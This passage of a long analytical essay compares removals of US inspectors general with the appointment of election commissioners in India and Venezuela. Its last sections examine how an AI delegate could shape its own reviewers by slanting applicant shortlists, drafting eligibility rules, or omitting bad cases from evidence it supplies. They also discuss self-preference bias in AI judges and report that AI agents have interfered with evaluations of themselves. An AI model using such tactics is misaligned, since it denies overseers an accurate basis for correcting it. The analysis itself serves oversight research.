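| Fixed term | Usually none | Seven years | 14 years |
| Limit on dismissal | Notice and reasons to Congress | Inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | "For cause" |
| Is the limit valid? | Undecided | No | Yes, according to the *Cook* majority |
| In office during the lawsuit? | No | A trial court reinstated Slaughter, but the Supreme Court suspended the order | Yes |

*Cook* does little to help the inspectors general directly. The Court based Governor Cook's right to a hearing on an old rule about officials with fixed terms, and most inspectors general have no fixed term. Cook also got an order that kept her in a job she was still doing, whereas the inspectors general had been locked out of their buildings for weeks before they sued.

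But part of the reasoning applies to any watchdog. Roberts wrote that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it and weigh it when deciding "what to say and how to vote". An inspector general deciding whether to open an inquiry into a cabinet secretary has the same worry. The Court limited the protection to the Federal Reserve because of the bank's history, not because other officials are immune to this pressure. The *Slaughter* dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, and the majority's historical answer explains the origin of the exception better than it explains why other agencies should be excluded.

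*Cook* is also an interim ruling, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes. Trump can try again to remove Cook after giving her notice and a chance to respond, and the courts have not yet decided whether the mortgage allegations are true or would amount to cause for removal.

Congress can also protect evidence about the executive by giving more of the work to the Government Accountability Office, an audit agency that answers to Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. An auditor who only reports findings does not need executive power, so *Slaughter* poses less of a threat to this arrangement than to an inspector general protected from removal.

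### The offices after the dismissals

The dismissals changed who decided which inquiries to open and whether to tell Congress when an agency obstructed one. Acting heads took over the vacant posts, and the inspectors general's combined staff of about 14,000 hardly changed in size.

The clearest example is at the Education Department, where René Rocque, the acting inspector general, told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. Trump then replaced her, and by September 2025 he had replaced three acting inspectors general in all, Government Executive reported. The 2022 amendment allowed this because the replacements already worked in inspectors general's offices. It barred acting appointments like Elliott's and Akard's but still let him choose from a large staff.

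Trump also began to fill the permanent posts. By September 2025 the Senate had confirmed two of his nominees, Peter Thomson at the CIA and Cheryl Mason at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Democrats objected that Mason had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she would investigate. Trump nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department post. These appointments went through the normal procedure, but the dismissals had created most of the vacancies.

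Inspectors general also came under financial pressure. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from their shared council, and the website where many of them publish their reports went offline for a time.

The effect of the dismissals on audits is harder to measure. Inspectors general reported about $93 billion in potential savings in 2023, but a few large audits can change that total by billions from year to year. Many reports also take more than a year to write, so those published in 2025 often came from work that the dismissed officials had started. A count of reports would leave out inquiries that nobody opened. The agencies under review were also shrinking, which would have changed the amount of auditing even if the inspectors general had stayed.

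Timing matters more for the president's tenure. In 2025 his own party controlled Congress and was unlikely to impeach him on any evidence. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 election, so from January 2027 their committees will be able to call witnesses and demand documents. But an agency can fight a subpoena in court for months, whereas an inspector general already works inside the agency and has a legal right to see its records.

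## Who appoints the election commissioners: India and Venezuela

After *Slaughter*, Trump also removed members of the Election Assistance Commission, which distributes federal grants to the states, oversees the testing of voting systems and maintains the national voter registration form. PBS's *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting* reported that the move was unlikely to have much effect on the November midterms. State and local officials run American elections, so a president gains little by controlling that commission. In India and Venezuela, a single commission runs national elections, and whoever appoints its members has much more influence over who stays in power.

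### What a commission decides

An election commission usually keeps the voter roll, accepts or rejects candidates, organises the count and announces the result. India's also registers parties, settles disputes between rival factions of a party and can ban a candidate from campaigning, as a lawyer for the petitioners told the judges in Joseph (2023), *Anoop Baranwal versus Union of India*. Another lawyer in the case argued that a commission could abuse its role just by manipulating the election schedule.

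An election commission's powers cover several steps between the voters' choice and the official result, so they almost directly affect whether an incumbent stays in office. At the last step, the commission can override the votes by declaring the losing candidate elected, and that candidate takes office unless courts, protesters or the military intervene.

Control of the voter roll is less visible. In June 2025, months before a state election in Bihar, India's commission ordered a fresh registration of voters there and gave people until 25 July to submit forms. LawStreet Journal reported that the draft roll left out about 6.5 million people and that the final roll had 74.2 million names, down from 78.9 million. The commission cited deaths, migration and duplicate entries, while opponents warned of mass exclusion. The Supreme Court upheld the exercise in May 2026 (Supreme Court Observer's *Revision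 of Electoral Rolls in Bihar*). Chief Justice Surya Kant wrote that before a government can count votes, "it must first know whose votes may be counted" (The Leaflet's *Must know whose votes may be counted*).

The Bihar roll shrank by about 6 percent. A cut of that size changes a result only if it removes one side's supporters at a higher rate than the other's. Suppose 520 of a district's 1,000 voters support the opposition and 480 support the government. If the commission removes 60 people at random, the opposition still wins, by about 489 to 451. If 51 of the 60 are opposition supporters, the government wins by 471 to 469. The Bihar totals alone therefore do not show whether the revision favoured anyone.

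### Three ways of choosing India's commissioners

Under India's constitution, the president appoints the Chief Election Commissioner and the other commissioners, subject to any law that Parliament makes. For more than 70 years Parliament made no such law, and presidents followed the prime minister's recommendation.

In March 2023 five judges of India's Supreme Court ended the executive's practice of choosing election commissioners, holding that a commission could not be robustly independent if the executive, which has a critical stake in elections, chose its members (Verdictum's *CJI Surya Kant Recuses From Election Commissioners Appointment Case*). Until Parliament legislated, a panel of the prime minister, the Leader of the Opposition and the Chief Justice would advise the president on appointments. No seat fell vacant that year, so the panel never chose anyone.

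In December 2023, Parliament passed an Act that kept the prime minister and the Leader of the Opposition on the selection panel but replaced the Chief Justice with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister nominates. This changed who selects the commissioners, and it took only an ordinary law. Fidesz had to end the terms of Hungary's election commissioners early to replace them, whereas India's government could wait for vacancies.

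*Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026) describes two further provisions that petitioners have challenged. A search committee made up of the law minister, as chair, and two senior civil servants draws up a list of five names, but the panel may ignore the list and consider anyone else. The Act also states that a vacancy on the panel does not by itself invalidate an appointment, so an appointment could stand even if the opposition's seat were empty.

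### Two votes out of three

Suppose a panel has *n* members and an appointment needs *q* votes. A government that controls *g* members can appoint alone if

*g* ≥ *q*

An opposition with *o* members can block an appointment alone if

*o* > *n* − *q*

Under India's 2023 Act, the committee that selects election commissioners has three members, two from the government and one from the opposition. If a majority decides, two votes are enough, so the government can make every choice without the opposition being able to block it.

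| Panel | Government | Opposition | Others | Votes needed | Can the government appoint alone? | Can the opposition block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice before 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Supreme Court's panel, March 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No | No |
| 2023 Act | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Proposal of 2002 | Up to 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Yes, if it has all three | No |
| 2023 Act's members, deciding unanimously | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | No | Yes |

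In 2002, a national commission on the constitution proposed a panel made up of the prime minister, the opposition leaders in both houses, the Speaker of the lower house and the deputy chairman of the upper house. PRS Legislative Research's *A law passed by Parliament could help* suggests that such a panel may be better than one with the Chief Justice, because other judges might find it hard to review a decision in which their chief took part. The Supreme Court's panel does have that drawback. But a governing majority normally elects the Speaker, and often the deputy chairman too, so the commission's panel could replace a 2–1 government majority with a 3–2 one.

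Raising the number of votes needed for an appointment limits the executive's control more than adding seats to the panel does. When the judges discussed South Africa's rules in May 2026, the lawyer Shadan Farasat said that in a parliamentary system a simple majority of the legislature may just mean the executive, whereas a two-thirds majority may not (LiveLaw's *Challenge To Election Commissioners' Law* (2026)). Requiring unanimity would give India's opposition a veto, but the panel would then need a way to break deadlocks. The same reasoning applies to any appointing panel, including one that picks the reviewers of an AI delegate.

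The government first used its two votes in March 2024. One commissioner had retired in February and another unexpectedly resigned on 9 March, which left the Chief Election Commissioner as the only member shortly before a general election. On 13 March the Supreme Court scheduled a hearing for 15 March on a request to suspend the Act. The president appointed two former civil servants on 14 March, after Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Home Minister Amit Shah and the opposition's Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury had met to make the selection. Chowdhury dissented, complaining that he had seen the shortlist only ten minutes before the meeting, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenges to the Appointment of Election Commissioners Act, 2023*. The court declined to suspend the Act.

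Modi's party lost its majority in that election and stayed in government only with coalition partners. That result is hard to reconcile with a commission that could deliver whatever outcome the government wanted, though it does not prove that the commission was neutral. Distrust of the commission has grown anyway. In autumn 2026, people protested in Delhi over the Chief Election Commissioner, and the Leader of the Opposition marched to the Supreme Court (Supreme Court Observer's *ECI appointments*).

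### Judges who will never be Chief Justice

A ruling against the Act could put the Chief Justice back on the panel, so a Chief Justice who heard the case would be deciding whether to give his own office more power. Chief Justice Sanjiv Khanna recused himself from the case in December 2024. Chief Justice Surya Kant did the same in March 2026, citing a conflict of interest between his position and what the petitioners wanted.

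He also sent the case to judges who were not in line to become Chief Justice, so that "nobody can say anything", as Verdictum quotes him. This is possible because India's Chief Justices are by convention appointed in order of seniority, so future holders of the post can be predicted years ahead.

This removed the personal stake, but the remaining judges still belonged to a court whose head might gain a seat, and the Chief Justice still decided which of them would hear the case. This illustrates Vermeule's point that a fully impartial judge is sometimes unavailable. The precaution was still worth taking because it had few drawbacks and dealt with the most obvious conflict.

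### The split of 23 September 2026

Justices Dipankar Datta and Satish Chandra Sharma heard the case on five days between May and July 2026. After the challengers had finished arguing that the Act was invalid, the government's lawyers asked for a larger bench. Article 145(3) of the constitution requires at least five judges to decide a substantial question about the constitution's meaning. The challengers objected that the government had not raised this point in its written reply, and one of their lawyers said the government raised it only after the court had listed the case for the 28th time.

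The government mainly argued that the constitution gives Parliament the power to make this law, and that the 2023 panel was an interim measure that could not permanently limit Parliament's choices. Attorney General R. Venkataramani said that Parliament could not be "gagged" merely because another model was possible, and that anyone alleging interference should prove it with facts. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta added that judges may not presume bad faith or strike down a law because they prefer a different design (Supreme Court Observer's *ECI Appointments Act, 2023*).

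Farasat answered that Parliament may design the procedure as it likes, provided the executive does not dominate it. This is the better reading of the 2023 judgment. The judges objected to executive control, and a law that restores it is open to the same objection even though Parliament passed it. Requiring proof of interference also sets a test that is hard to meet, because a commissioner who owes the government a favour can help it without being told to. Datta also pointed out that Parliament had kept the Chief Justice on the panels that select the head of the Central Bureau of Investigation and the members of the anti-corruption ombudsman.

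The two judges disagreed on whether they could decide the case themselves.

| | Justice Datta | Justice Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case need five judges? | No | Yes |
| Why? | The 2023 judgment settled the principle, and only its application remains | No earlier judgment decided whether Parliament may leave out a neutral selector |
| View of the Act | Provisional doubts about its independence | Left to the larger bench |

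IANS's *CEC, ECs appointment law* (2026) reported that Datta accepted that the 2023 panel was temporary and that nothing in the judgment obliged Parliament to include the Chief Justice. The Act might therefore survive a direct challenge to that omission. But he thought it also had to pass a "perception test", meaning that the selection had to be independent and look independent (The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026)).

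He doubted that it could. A minister "cannot be expected to defy his own nominator", he wrote, and the cabinet's collective responsibility would also stop the minister from opposing the prime minister. The opposition leader's presence was therefore "largely ornamental", according to Choudhury's *LoP reduced to ornamental role in selection of Election Commissioners*. These opinions were provisional, so they did not strike anything down.

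Sharma took an argument from the separation of powers more seriously. India's senior judges have the leading role in choosing new judges, through a body called the collegium. Mehta argued that if judicial independence justifies keeping outsiders out of that process, the executive's independence deserves similar respect. Datta rejected the comparison and called "Judges appointing Judges" a myth, because in his view the executive has decisive control over judicial appointments too (Choudhury, in *Is EC appointment law void solely because selection panel is executive heavy?*). A simpler objection is that governments have to win elections to stay in office, so they have a stake in who runs them, and ordinary judicial appointments involve no comparable stake.

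Sharma was nevertheless probably right that the case belonged with five judges. The 2023 court was filling a gap that Parliament had left, and it did not have to decide how far Parliament could depart from the court's solution. Both judges acknowledged that referring the case would delay a decision while the Act stayed in force. In their joint order, they noted that some references to larger benches remain unresolved for years, and they asked the Chief Justice to consider a permanent five-judge bench for constitutional questions.

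On 20 November, the Chief Justice's bench declined to schedule a separate hearing on a request to recall the split verdict and left the request to the larger bench (Deccan Chronicle's *Constitution Bench To Hear CEC Law Plea* (2026)). Five judges, led by Justice M. M. Sundresh, are due to begin hearing the case on 8 December 2026, according to Choudhury's *Supreme Court constitutes 5-judge Constitution Bench*. They could uphold the Act, restore the 2023 panel or require some other neutral member.

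### Venezuela: a council replaced before the vote

On paper, Venezuela protects its election commission far better than India does. The 1999 constitution makes the National Electoral Council part of a separate branch of government. Its five members must have no party ties and serve seven-year terms. Civil society groups nominate three, university faculties of law and politics nominate one, and a group of state watchdogs nominates one. The National Assembly then elects them by a two-thirds vote.

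These rules have often failed. In 2003, 2014 and 2020 the Supreme Tribunal named council members itself, saying the Assembly had not done so. In 2021 an Assembly dominated by President Nicolás Maduro's party elected a council with three members close to the government and two close to the opposition. European Union observers called it the most balanced council in 20 years.

That council was meant to serve until 2028. In June 2023, a year before the presidential election was due, its pro-government members resigned together, and in August the Assembly elected five new members. The balance was again three to two, so counting seats by party would have missed what changed. The council's new president was Elvis Amoroso, who as comptroller general had banned opposition politicians from office, including María Corina Machado, the favourite to challenge Maduro.

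Machado won the opposition's primary with more than 90 percent of the vote, but the Supreme Tribunal upheld her ban. Her chosen substitute could not access the online system for registering candidates, so the opposition entered Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat. Millions of Venezuelans had left the country, but only about 69,000 could vote from abroad. In May 2024 the council withdrew its invitation to European Union observers. Maduro's side had used its control over candidacies, the voter roll and outside observers before the election, but it still seems to have lost the vote.

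### The count of July 2024

Venezuelans vote on machines. When a polling station closes, each machine prints a tally sheet and sends its totals to the council. Party witnesses are entitled to copies. After the vote on 28 July, opposition volunteers collected these copies from most of the country's roughly 30,000 machines, scanned them and put them online.

| Source | Share of the count covered | Maduro | González |
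|---|---|---|---|
| Council, night of the election | 80% | 51.2% | 44.2% |
| Council, 2 August | 97% | 52.0% | 43.2% |
| Opposition's tally sheets | More than 80% | 30% | 67% |

The missing sheets could not have reversed the opposition's result. If the published sheets covered exactly 80 percent of the votes and Maduro won all of the remaining 20 percent, he would have finished with 0.8 × 30 + 20 = 44 percent, and González with 0.8 × 67 = about 54 percent. The dispute therefore depends on whether the published sheets are genuine.

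The council could have settled that by publishing its results for each machine, as it had in earlier elections. It never did, and it blamed a cyberattack for delays. Its first announcement gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. Those figures are exactly 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 percent of the total, rounded to the nearest vote. Real counts almost never match one-decimal percentages so exactly. An official might have innocently calculated the votes from rounded percentages, but the announced totals would still not be an actual count.

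The Carter Center, an American organisation that observed the election at the council's invitation, concluded within two days that the election could not be considered democratic. It later judged the opposition's sheets to be genuine, and in October it showed originals to the Organization of American States. A United Nations panel of four experts found that the council had failed to meet basic standards of transparency and integrity. The panel knew of no other modern democratic election in which officials had declared a winner without publishing detailed results. It checked a small sample of the opposition's sheets, which had all the security features of originals, but did not verify the whole set. Together, these findings are very strong evidence that González won.

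Neither the opposition's members on the council nor the courts changed the announcement. In August, Juan Carlos Delpino, one of the two members linked to the opposition, publicly criticised the lack of transparency, but he could not outvote the majority. Maduro asked the Supreme Tribunal to review the election. Its electoral chamber, where Chávez had secured a majority by enlarging the court, confirmed Maduro's victory on 22 August without releasing the tallies. The authorities arrested about 2,000 people after protests over the result, and González fled to Spain in September.

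Maduro began a third term in January 2025 and held office until 3 January 2026, when American forces seized him in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, rather than González. The council's announcement, with the help of the court and the security forces, had kept Maduro in power for 17 months after the vote.

Witnesses' copies of the paper trail made it obvious to anyone who checked them that the result was false, which no reform of the appointment rules would have done. But the evidence did not lead to a remedy, because nobody in Venezuela with the power to act on it was willing to.

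### Do independent commissions run cleaner elections?

Venezuela's electoral council is formally independent, while in Denmark a government ministry oversees elections that few people question. A simple comparison of commissions' legal status and election quality across many countries would be misleading, because countries with a history of fraud are the most likely to create an independent commission, and old democracies with trusted civil servants have less need of one.

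Studies have reached different conclusions about independent election commissions. Hartlyn, McCoy and Mustillo (2008), in *Electoral Governance Matters*, compared Latin American elections and found that professional, independent commissions were associated with better elections, after allowing for other political and economic differences. Birch (2008), in *Electoral Institutions and Popular Confidence in Electoral Processes*, used voter surveys from a wider range of democracies and found no sign that commissions' formal independence raised confidence in elections. The two studies measured different things, since voters' confidence in an election may not match its quality.

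*When Guardians Matter Most* (van Ham and Lindberg 2015) examines the conditions under which a commission's design affects the integrity of elections. *Getting Away with Foul Play?* (Birch and van Ham 2017), which uses data on more than 1,000 national elections between 1990 and 2012, finds that active courts, media or civil society can partly make up for a commission's lack of real independence. Venezuela had an active civil society, but its courts were not independent and did not make up for the commission's lack of independence.

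Much of this research relies on V-Dem, a project based in Sweden that asks several experts on each country to rate that country's institutions. One question is whether the election commission can apply the law impartially in practice. A statistical model adjusts for some experts being stricter than others. V-Dem updates the ratings every year, so researchers can track a commission's loss of independence even when its legal status stays the same.

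In these data, countries with more autonomous commissions generally have cleaner elections, but part of the link may be circular. The same experts often rate both, and those who believe an election was rigged are likely to give the commission that ran it a low rating. A government that is willing to accept defeat may also permit both an autonomous commission and a fair vote, without one causing the other. The ratings do not settle contested cases either. V-Dem's 2021 report downgraded India to an "electoral autocracy", and the Indian government rejected the judgment as biased.

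A better test would compare a country before and after it changes who selects its commissioners, alongside similar countries that made no such change. India's 2023 Act could eventually provide one such comparison, though only one general election has been held under it so far.

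## How an AI system could shape its own reviewers

India's prime minister controls two of the three votes on the panel that chooses election commissioners. An AI delegate could influence the choice of its reviewers without a vote, for example by ranking the applicants before a human selector sees them. This influence would affect the delegate's tenure directly if the reviewers decide whether it keeps its authority, and indirectly if they only supply evidence to whoever does.

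### When a delegate has an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use *causal influence diagrams* to work out which parts of its surroundings a system has reason to influence. A diagram contains the system's decision, its objective and the things in between, with arrows running from causes to effects. For a delegate under review, two chains of arrows matter:

- action → quality of the work → renewal decision → objective
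- action → composition of the panel → renewal decision → objective

Madison relied on officeholders earning another term by serving well. But an officeholder can also gain another term, without doing better work, by changing who sits on the body that makes the decision.

Everitt and colleagues call the reason to use such a chain an *instrumental control incentive*. Write *U* for the objective, *C* for the panel's composition and *C*ₐ for the composition that would follow from action *a*. The delegate has this incentive over composition if, under every optimal policy, some action *a* gives

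E[*U* when composition is *C*ₐ] ≠ E[*U*]

where E means the expected value. On the left, only composition responds to *a*, while the delegate's other effects stay as they were. The formula therefore isolates what the delegate could gain or lose through composition alone.

By their theorem, a diagram allows this incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through composition to the objective. Such a path may exist without creating an incentive. For example, if every eligible reviewer would reach the same verdict, the delegate gains nothing by changing who sits on the panel. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is, and it depends on the designers knowing what causes what.

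An AI delegate can have an incentive to influence the panel that reviews it even if nobody writes "stay in office" into its objective. If the objective counts results after the renewal date, the delegate would lose some of those results by losing its authority. But even a strong incentive does not prove that a particular system will act on it, because training does not always produce a system that pursues its objective in every available way.

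Designers have two ways to stop a delegate from benefiting by reshaping the panel that reviews it. They can set institutional rules that prevent the delegate's actions from affecting who sits on the panel, or they can change the delegate's objective so that a friendlier panel no longer improves its score. People writing constitutions have to rely mostly on institutional rules, because they can't redesign politicians' ambitions.

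### Changing the objective

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts. If its reward is the number of clicks, it has an incentive to make users' opinions more predictable. They suggest changing the objective, so that the system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. Similarly, a delegate could be scored by the verdict its original panel would have given.

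Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this idea into a general method. They call part of a system's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A panel's composition fits both conditions, since few designers could specify the ideal panel and one replaced member may reverse its verdict. The method has four steps:

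1. The designers decide what counts as delicate.
2. They choose a default, such as the behaviour of a policy they trust, and estimate how the delicate part would develop under it.
3. They score each possible action as if the delicate part had developed that way, whatever the action would really do to it.
4. They train the system on those scores.

Suppose a delegate draws up the shortlist for the panel that decides whether to renew it. It earns one point for an honest shortlist, none for a slanted one, and another ten if the panel renews it. A panel chosen from the honest shortlist would have a 40 percent chance of renewing it, and one chosen from the slanted shortlist would have a 70 percent chance.

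| Objective | Honest shortlist | Slanted shortlist | Better for the delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 | 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Slanted |
| Path-specific, with the honest panel as the default | 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 | 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | Honest |
| Renewal left out | 1 | 0 | Honest |

The path-specific objective removes the reward for slanting the shortlist but doesn't reward fairness. Without the one point for honesty, the delegate would score four whether or not it slanted the list, so it would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

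Leaving renewal out of the objective is simpler, but it removes the incentive to earn renewal through good work. That loss would be serious with a politician but may matter less with an AI delegate, whose designers can reward good work directly if they can measure it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a small problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route for a reward of ten. The path-specific agent, which is trained with their method, takes the long route for a reward of one, though it uses the short route if the person ends up in the river by accident. Similarly, a delegate trained with this method would have no incentive to get a critic removed, but it could still take advantage if someone else removed one.

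The main limitation is that a system with no incentive to influence the delicate part can still damage it as a side effect. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove. Designers must also draw the right diagram, observe the delicate part well enough to predict it, and estimate what would have happened under the default. When effects unfold over several steps, designers generally cannot get that last estimate from experiments, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

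### A recommender that changes its users

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studied what happens when a system's behaviour changes the data it later receives. In the simulation, recommenders choose which topics to show users. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see.

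A recommender can improve its score by predicting its users better or by ending up with more predictable users. When the mix of returning users changes, the result resembles the Curley effect, except that the system gains by attracting favourable users rather than by driving others away. Krueger and his co-authors warned that changing the training method could make a system start to exploit an incentive that had not previously affected its behaviour.

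One proposed remedy is to move recommenders between groups of users during training, so that a system benefits less from the changes it causes. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated a simulation of this 100 times, it slowed the drift in users' preferences at first but increased it later. Moving the systems around had also made their predictions more accurate, so users saw more of what they already liked and their preferences shifted faster.

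Path-specific objectives reduced the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, which shows the problem of stability in practice.

The method protected users' preferences but had no noticeable effect on who used the platform. Farquhar and colleagues left the makeup of the user base unprotected on purpose, because they thought it legitimate for a recommender to win loyal users through good service. For a delegate under review, the membership of the reviewing body most needs protection, and designers who copied this choice would leave it unprotected.

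### Screening the applicants

An AI system that screens applicants for a review panel can influence the panel even if its members are chosen at random. Suppose 30 percent of a large pool of qualified people would be lenient reviewers, and officials draw three members by lot. The chance of a lenient majority is about 22 percent. If the system's shortlist raises the lenient share to 60 percent, that chance rises to about 65 percent. California's commission has a similar weak point, because three state auditors choose the 60 names that go forward to the strikes and the draw.

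An AI system could slant the choice of its reviewers unintentionally. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses earlier experiments in which language models chose between texts. The models shared a preference for text written by models, but the study detected no extra preference for their own. A model screening written applications might therefore favour applicants who had used a model to write theirs. Those applicants might also be more lenient towards an AI delegate, but that is a guess, and the experiments did not involve choosing reviewers.

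A path-specific objective would not correct this kind of slant, because the delegate would not be favouring those applicants in order to win renewal. The delegate's selectors would have to compare its shortlist with one that people drew up independently.

### Drafting the eligibility rules

Whoever writes the qualifications for a panel can exclude people without naming them, as Hungary's requirement of domestic judicial experience excluded András Baka. An AI delegate might similarly propose that its reviewers must have long experience with systems of its type. This rule would favour the developer's former staff and satisfied customers over outside critics, even though it sounds sensible.

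This argument rests on what politicians have done, and it doesn't show that an AI system would do the same. But models already help write rules about themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. It sets out how Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them.

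Anthropic published this contribution, and the two lead authors are people. The document governs the models' conduct, not the qualifications of their reviewers. It is evidence that a model can help draft rules about itself, but not that any model has misused that role.

### Supplying the panel's analysis

An AI system that prepares the evidence for its own review can change the panel's renewal decision through what it prepares, even if the panel's members stay the same. A rule that protects only the panel's membership would not prevent this.

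Suppose a delegate has handled 1,000 cases and 50 went badly. The panel would end the delegate's authority if the share of bad cases were above 3 percent. A fair sample of 200 would contain about ten bad cases, or 5 percent. If the delegate leaves out five of them, the panel sees five bad cases in 195, or 2.6 percent, and renews the delegate's authority, even though every case in the file is genuine and the panel has applied its own standard correctly.

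The delegate may still be the best source of information about its own work. Vermeule's point about expertise applies here, since excluding the delegate from its own review could leave the panel knowing less. The danger depends on whether the panel can check the delegate's report. Members can test the report's argument if they can open the original records and choose their own sample. If the report is all they have, the delegate controls what they know, much as a president gains some control over what Congress learns by dismissing an inspector general.

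AI agents have already interfered with evaluations of their own behaviour, as OpenAI reported in 2026.

### Models that judge their relatives

A model's reviewer can also be another copy of it or a related model. Developers already use models to help train and assess models. Claude models use their constitution to generate additional training material, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The constitution also plays a part in ranking possible responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). One generation of models can therefore influence the next, although people at the company decide how to use the results.

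Researchers have tested whether such judges unfairly favour their own answers. Comparing scores alone cannot show this, because a judge's own answers may deserve the higher scores. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites research which found that, on tasks with checkable answers, most of strong judges' self-preference was justified in this way. Better tests hold answer quality constant or compare how different judges rate the same answer.

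*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each judge ranked its own medical answer with how outside judges ranked it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text.

Other researchers tested whether judges prefer models from their own *family*, meaning the same developer's line of models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much more often a judge preferred feedback from smaller models in its own family than the other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, separated family leniency from each judge's general strictness and each model's general quality. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also subtracted human ratings of the same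 answers.

| Study | What the judges did | Preference for themselves or their family |
|---|---|---|
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | Ranked medical answers | Every judge favoured its own answer, and favoured its family's answers by about as much |
| *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* | Compared answers of equal quality | Eight models favoured themselves, nine did the opposite and three were near zero; scores ran from +0.307 to −0.229 |
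| *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* | Judged outputs of models that handle images | All the models tested favoured themselves; nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family were also positive |
| *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* | Chose between pieces of feedback on stories | Win rates for the judge's family shifted by +3.8%, +2.6% and −2.8% |
| *CAREBench* | Made 7,489 decisions on whether answers were acceptable | Modest leniency towards the same family, which did not substantially change how the models compared |
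| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* | Scored answers from three models | Between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, none statistically significant |

These results do not support a general rule that AI judges favour themselves. The bias varies by model and task, and some judges are harder on their own answers than on others'. Several studies cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 3 to 12 points. An advantage of that size would decide a review only if the delegate were already close to the pass mark.

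Hiding the author's name does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. In the medical study, the bias appeared when authorship was hidden and was about 8 percent smaller when it was disclosed. The researchers describe the effect as a model's affinity for its own kind of output. Other work links self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge, whoever wrote it.

Removing exact copies of an AI system from its review panel may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels whose members never score their own outputs, so any remaining overlap is between model families. It cites evidence that judges favour models that work similarly to themselves, which may include models from other developers.

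Copies cause a further problem even if they are unbiased. Suppose each of five reviewers has an 80 percent chance of noticing a serious fault, and three must notice it for the panel to act. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the panel catches the fault about 94 percent of the time. If the reviewers are copies that always miss the same things, it catches the fault only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

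### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules about how a model may affect its own oversight. The rules are meant to keep the model's own dispositions from leading it to shape that oversight, by training it not to seek influence that its overseers have not approved.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. It asks Claude not to influence the training of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people it answers to have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. If asked to evaluate its copies or successors, Claude should show them no special leniency. It may object to a decision, but only through legitimate channels.

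OpenAI strengthened its own rules on 29 October 2026 with the revision announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a new principle on oversight, which developers and users cannot override. GPT models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct or replace them, or shut them down. They may not directly or indirectly conceal or falsify relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring. The same duties apply to human control of future models.

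The previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec already told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but it had no separate section on cooperating with oversight. The new version adds one, and also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test. If models behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use, reviewers can rely more on what they measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomed the oversight section and noted a rule against using delegation or indirect action to get around restrictions.

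Concealing evidence from a panel would clearly break OpenAI's rule, and judging a copy of itself leniently would break Anthropic's. Screening applicants is a harder case. A delegate that recommends a qualified but lenient reviewer has hidden nothing and has not resisted correction. Whether it has evaded monitoring "indirectly" depends on why it made the recommendation, which may be hard to establish.

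Both sets of rules also depend heavily on authorisation. Officials who ask a delegate to draw up a shortlist have approved some influence over its reviewers, even if they did not think of it that way. A model could therefore follow its instructions faithfully and still help choose its own reviewers. The officials who assign the work are better placed than the model to prevent this.

Published rules also describe what a developer intends, which may differ from what a model does. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a caveat repeated in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). An outside reviewer still has to check the model's behaviour.

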